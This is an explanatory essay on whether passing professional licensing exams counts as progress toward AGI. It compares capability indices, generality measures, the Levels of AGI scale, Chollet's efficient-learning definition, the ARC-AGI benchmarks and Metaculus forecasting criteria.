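If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise those differences fairly well. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one such number, fitted to results from many benchmarks. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, much as item response theory does for candidates and questions, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. This helps track progress when old benchmarks become too easy. But two models can have the same index while one is better at mathematics and the other at law, so a law firm would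 still need the separate scores.

Predictions also become less reliable the more the new task differs from the old ones. The 19 sets of puzzles all had multiple-choice answers and came from the same benchmark. One general score would have poorly predicted Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rank on the accounting tasks or ChatGPT's weak history essays in the Tokyo exams.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

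Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality, meaning how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks. They identify three assumptions behind current testing:

- **Generality:** a good system should do well on many kinds of task.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can represent everything that matters.
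- **Realism:** intelligence is a real property that explains success on the tasks.

They accept only generality. Like Thomson, they argue that scores can correlate because tasks make overlapping demands, so there is no need to assume a hidden property called intelligence. They define the generality of a model M as

E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the model's score on task t and Q describes how often each task comes up.

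Their main argument is a thought experiment about three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot on all three games and succeeds. Another trains it only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third tries to build in "athletic intelligence" and fails because the three games make incompatible demands. But Dhar and colleagues assume the demands are incompatible. The successful robot also learns a representation that transfers between the games, which is much like a general athletic ability. The example shows that an evaluator can measure breadth without a theory of intelligence, but it does not show that no general ability exists.

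Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average can hide important differences. They therefore look at how a model's success rate, ψ(h), changes with the difficulty h of the tasks. Following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others, they calculate the spread of the model's successes and take its reciprocal as a second measure of generality:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1 / S

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. Suppose task difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Model X solves every task up to 5 and none above it, while model Y solves half of the tasks at every level. Both score 50 percent overall, but Γ is about 0.31 for X and 0.15 for Y. X counts as more general because it fails only on hard tasks, which also makes it easier to know when to rely on it.

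Γ is useful only for comparing models with similar average scores. Model Z solves only tasks below difficulty 1, yet its Γ is about 3.5, more than ten times that of X, which solves everything Z can and much more.

For exam results to support a claim of generality in this sense, they would have to meet several conditions:

- Evaluators would define the range of tasks in advance and pick subjects from it at random, including some that developers had no particular reason to train for.
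- They would judge difficulty independently of the models' own results.
- In every subject, a model would solve nearly all the easy tasks and begin to fail only as they became harder.
- The pattern would hold again for newly chosen subjects.

The number of subjects matters as much as the number of questions. Ten thousand medical questions can measure a model's medical knowledge precisely and still leave its legal ability unknown. Dhar and colleagues' derivation includes an error term that shrinks only as the number of tasks increases, but their final formula omits it, which makes extra questions look more useful than they are.

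Existing exam results meet these conditions only in part. On the Spanish health exams, the models made their mistakes on the questions that candidates found harder, which is roughly what we would expect from one general ability. But all four exams were in health professions, not randomly chosen from a wider range of work. The pattern is weaker on the German exams, where models and students struggled with different questions, and weaker still on simple visual tasks that strong models get wrong.

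Even a random sample of subjects would support conclusions only about the range of subjects that evaluators had defined. To predict success on a task outside that range, evaluators would need a reason to think it draws on the same abilities as the tasks within it. Researchers who study general factors are looking for such a reason, which measuring breadth alone does not provide.

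## Would passing exams count as progress toward AGI?

Passing exams in medicine, finance and law is substantial progress toward AGI under some definitions and almost none under others. Neither the term nor its history settles how broad a machine's abilities have to be or how to test them. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on the risks of new technology, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" to researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities, because people were already calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence".

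### Breadth and level of performance

The best-known early case for treating a model's breadth as evidence of AGI is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. They gave an early version of GPT-4 tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete AGI. They wrote many of the tasks themselves because the model might have seen standard benchmarks in training. They also listed abilities the model lacked, including planning ahead and learning from experience.

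Later that year, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed separate scales for performance and generality in *Levels of AGI*. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel summarise the higher levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025):

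| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

On this scale, a system can reach a high level at a narrow task, as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, did when it reached "virtuoso". The general models of about 2024 were only "emerging" AGI, the level below "competent".

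An exam percentile doesn't place a model on this scale, because it compares the model with people who are mostly still trying to qualify, while the scale compares it with skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a version of the scale in which a general system must also handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, which a written exam does not test.

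According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues' scale judges a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a model's unusual way of reaching an answer would not count against its exam results. But the scale sets a minimum for each task, whereas a strong subject can make up for a weak one in an exam total, as it did for ChatGPT in Tokyo.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale for recognising only narrow and general systems, and propose five degrees of generality instead. Their version suits exam results better because a model that passes exams in several professions is clearly more than narrow, even if it is not fully general.

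### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that can think at least as well as a well-educated adult, across as wide a range of mental tasks. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human abilities are organised. The list has ten areas, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

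| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Written exams depend mainly on the first three areas, where GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points. It has only 28 of the 70 points in the other seven. Even if exams proved that a model was perfect in the first three areas, they would establish only 30 percent of what this definition requires, or somewhat more if they also tested reasoning and vision. They also miss much of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because 19 of the 30 points gained came from the other seven areas.

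One problem with the total is that it depends on the choice of equal weights. A model that couldn't store new memories could still score 90 percent, but it would be no better at learning a job over several months than a person with severe amnesia. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so its scores don't show how capable the leading models of late 2026 are.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing models and a sample of people on ten mental faculties, such as reasoning and attention, and then plotting a profile for each model with a separate score for each faculty. A model could score above the human median on all ten.

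That standard is stricter than it sounds. If people's scores follow bell curves and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 is above the median on all ten. A model could therefore fail the standard and still have a better profile than most people. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* mentions a related dispute over which humans should set the standard.

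### Doing the work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without someone directing each step.

Under this definition, exam results matter only as far as they predict performance at work. They were useful evidence in 2023, when there were few direct tests of professional work, but they add less now that there are more. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, the Berkeley benchmark of professional projects, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Those two scores are better evidence of how close Astra is to OpenAI's definition than another licensing exam result would be.

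### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is little evidence that the system can cope with something new.

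His formula averages over many tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Here priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test differs greatly from anything in that practice.

Suppose a law graduate and a model both have a skill of 0.9 on the bar exam, with a generalisation difficulty of 1. If the graduate needed 10 units of priors and experience and the model needed 1,000, their intelligence by Chollet's measure is 0.09 and 0.0009 respectively. A newer model with a skill of 0.99 that needed 2,000 units would get about 0.0005. It would score higher on the exam than the older model but be less intelligent by this measure.

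These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones for a large model. But the example shows why exam scores are weak evidence of intelligence under this definition. The scores measure only skill, and generalisation difficulty is low for a model that has practised on thousands of similar questions.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning. A person who learns slowly but eventually becomes an excellent doctor has something most people would call intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing models already satisfy them, while tests of efficient learning may measure a talent for one type of puzzle.

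### What ARC-AGI adds to exams

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure abilities that exams don't test. The first two versions use coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own hidden rule. The puzzles require very little knowledge, and a model cannot solve them by remembering facts. People find them fairly easy.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until December 2024, more than five years after its release, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the official cost limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 percent in early 2026. In 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles in the same format that are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. o3 scored 3 percent on it, as *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3 on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. ARC-AGI-2 was still nearly solved in less than a year, when Google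 reported 84.6 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles could differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

In ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions from March 2026, a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what the goal is, and plan a route to it. The score includes efficiency, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures by the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

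ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer moves than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that even models able to finish the games would need many more moves than people.

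ARC Prize nevertheless said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that range. They have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a game. When ARC Prize released the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra got the lower of its two scores.

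Counting moves measures how much experience a model needs once a game begins, but leaves out everything it learned in training. In Chollet's formula, the count covers part of the experience and none of the priors. Astra may have learned the rules quickly because it is good at learning, because it had practised on many similar games, or both.

### Exams in forecasting questions

Forecasters need a definition that someone can check, and exams are convenient for this. The best-known example is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question that a user named Anthony posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in January 2020. An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has four conditions that a single system must meet:

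- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by talking to it, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admission test, using only images of the pages and having had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
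- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The SAT condition still seems to be part of the question. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said models had met every condition except the Atari game. He credited GPT-4 with meeting the SAT condition, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test.

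This count is too generous. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the required 600, but the questions must be given only as images of whole pages, and OpenAI did not test it that way. A later model could probably meet that condition easily. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is much harder to meet, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has almost certainly seen more. A later quotation of the conditions omits this limit, so it may no longer apply. In OpenAI's tests, even GPT-4 scored only 87.5 percent on WinoGrande, the version of the Winograd test that the question suggests, so GPT-3 probably did not pass it.

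The limit on SAT exams is meant to test whether a model has learned to solve mathematics problems. A model that does well after seeing nine past papers has learned this. Without the limit, the condition would require only an ordinary exam score, and a model that had seen every past paper might reach it by learning how to take the SAT.

The personal blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the Atari condition has kept the question open. It argues that GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that played Atari games, together satisfied the spirit of the question in 2020. But the question requires a single system.

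Recent models have finished much longer games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast had Astra play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The game paused while Astra thought, and Astra received its character's position as well as screenshots. The Metaculus question allows only images and the standard controls, so a similar run of *Montezuma's Revenge* would not count.

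In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was April 2027. By October 2025 it was October 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028, although models had improved greatly. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast for Metaculus's more demanding question about a general AI system moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI, both dates should have moved later. They may instead doubt that anyone will soon demonstrate the last condition exactly as the first question requires.

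The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, defines AGI by performance in occupations rather than on exams. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AGI must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is more than 20 years after the Metaculus date for weakly general AI, and much of the gap must come from the different definitions. A model could pass every licensing exam and still fail the institute's standard if it were only as good as an average professional in one occupation.

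### The case for counting exams

People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to pass exams in many subjects without specific training for them. A single model now passes exams in medicine, finance and law, whereas the earlier programs that excelled at IQ tests were specialised. Models have also passed exams published after they were trained. This seems like at least some progress toward a general system.

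The usual reply is that exams turned out to require less general intelligence than we thought. This reply can be reasonable, although supporters call it moving the goalposts. Suppose the odds that a system is AGI are 1 to 100 before it takes an exam, and any AGI would pass. If only 5 percent of other systems would pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 20, which makes the probability of AGI about 17 percent. If we then discover that 90 percent of other systems would pass, the same result raises the probability only to about 1.1 percent.

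The calculation assumes that we can tell which systems are not AGI without looking at their exam results. Otherwise, a sceptic could dismiss any success by declaring that the model was not AGI. There was independent evidence that GPT-4 was not AGI, since OpenAI said that it did not learn from experience. The calculation also concerns only whether a system is already AGI. Passing exams can still be progress toward AGI, in the sense of removing one obstacle, even if it is weak evidence that no obstacles remain.

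In one respect, the argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for its exams, but developers have since trained models on large numbers of mathematics and science problems. A high score on such problems is still useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model's abilities emerged without specific practice.

The people who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived relied on broader achievements than exam results. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also predicted that people would look back on Astra as perhaps the model that marked AGI's creation (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).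 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said that AGI had arrived, but Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or further evidence.

Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. That is a fair criticism of claims that leave AGI undefined, but it does not rebut the more careful argument that a single model can now do many things that used to need separate programs.

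### The case against

Exams leave out learning over time, long tasks and new kinds of problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is the best-known critic of the claims about Astra. According to Expansión, he objects that announcing AGI without defining it confuses the debate, and that good results on certain benchmarks do not show general ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his 2022 definition of AGI, which requires an intelligence to be flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person. A licensing exam tests a little of this reliability but almost none of this resourcefulness.

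Learning over time is the clearest omission. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and plans. Hu Zhe, who wrote the Huxiu article, objects that Astra discarded each notation after use and did not build on it in later tasks. Software can save a model's notes and return them the next day, which would help with facts and procedures that the model can write down. It would help much less with the kind of judgement that a junior doctor develops from hundreds of patients and could not fully put into words.

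On long tasks, Huxiu cites an estimate that a model can complete tasks of up to 12 hours with 50 percent reliability, but only up to 70 minutes with 80 percent reliability. (The longer figure matches an estimate by the research organisation METR for Claude Opus 4.6, so it probably does not describe Astra.) If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its limit at 80 percent would be

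12 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 3.9 hours

The actual limit is much shorter, which suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. Exam questions would reveal little about this because they take only a few minutes each.

Models can now complete long tasks, though. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Claude Fable completed a later version of the game in about 50 hours in June. The article concludes that events have already disproved a prediction that AI would not play such a game as well as a typical ten-year-old.

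The argument from novelty has also weakened. Astra did better than typical human players in games it had never seen. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. If this is right, a model has contributed to something far more original than any exam requires. Critics can still say that games and proofs have clear rules for success, while new kinds of legal disputes and unusual medical cases often do not.

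Two people could agree on everything a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, because one defines AGI by economic value and the other by efficient learning. Hu Zhe's other argument, that everyone would recognise AGI and so the dispute itself shows it has not arrived, is therefore unconvincing.

An exam could test some of the missing abilities. Bar examiners, who already supply the law for the performance tasks, could invent a legal code, give candidates and models worked cases one at a time, and count how many each needs before answering new questions correctly. A month later, they could ask about the same code without providing any of the material again. A model that did as well as law graduates on both parts would have shown that it can learn unfamiliar rules from as few cases as they need and remember them a month later. A bar exam score cannot show either ability, so Chollet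 would have more reason to count this result as progress toward AGI.
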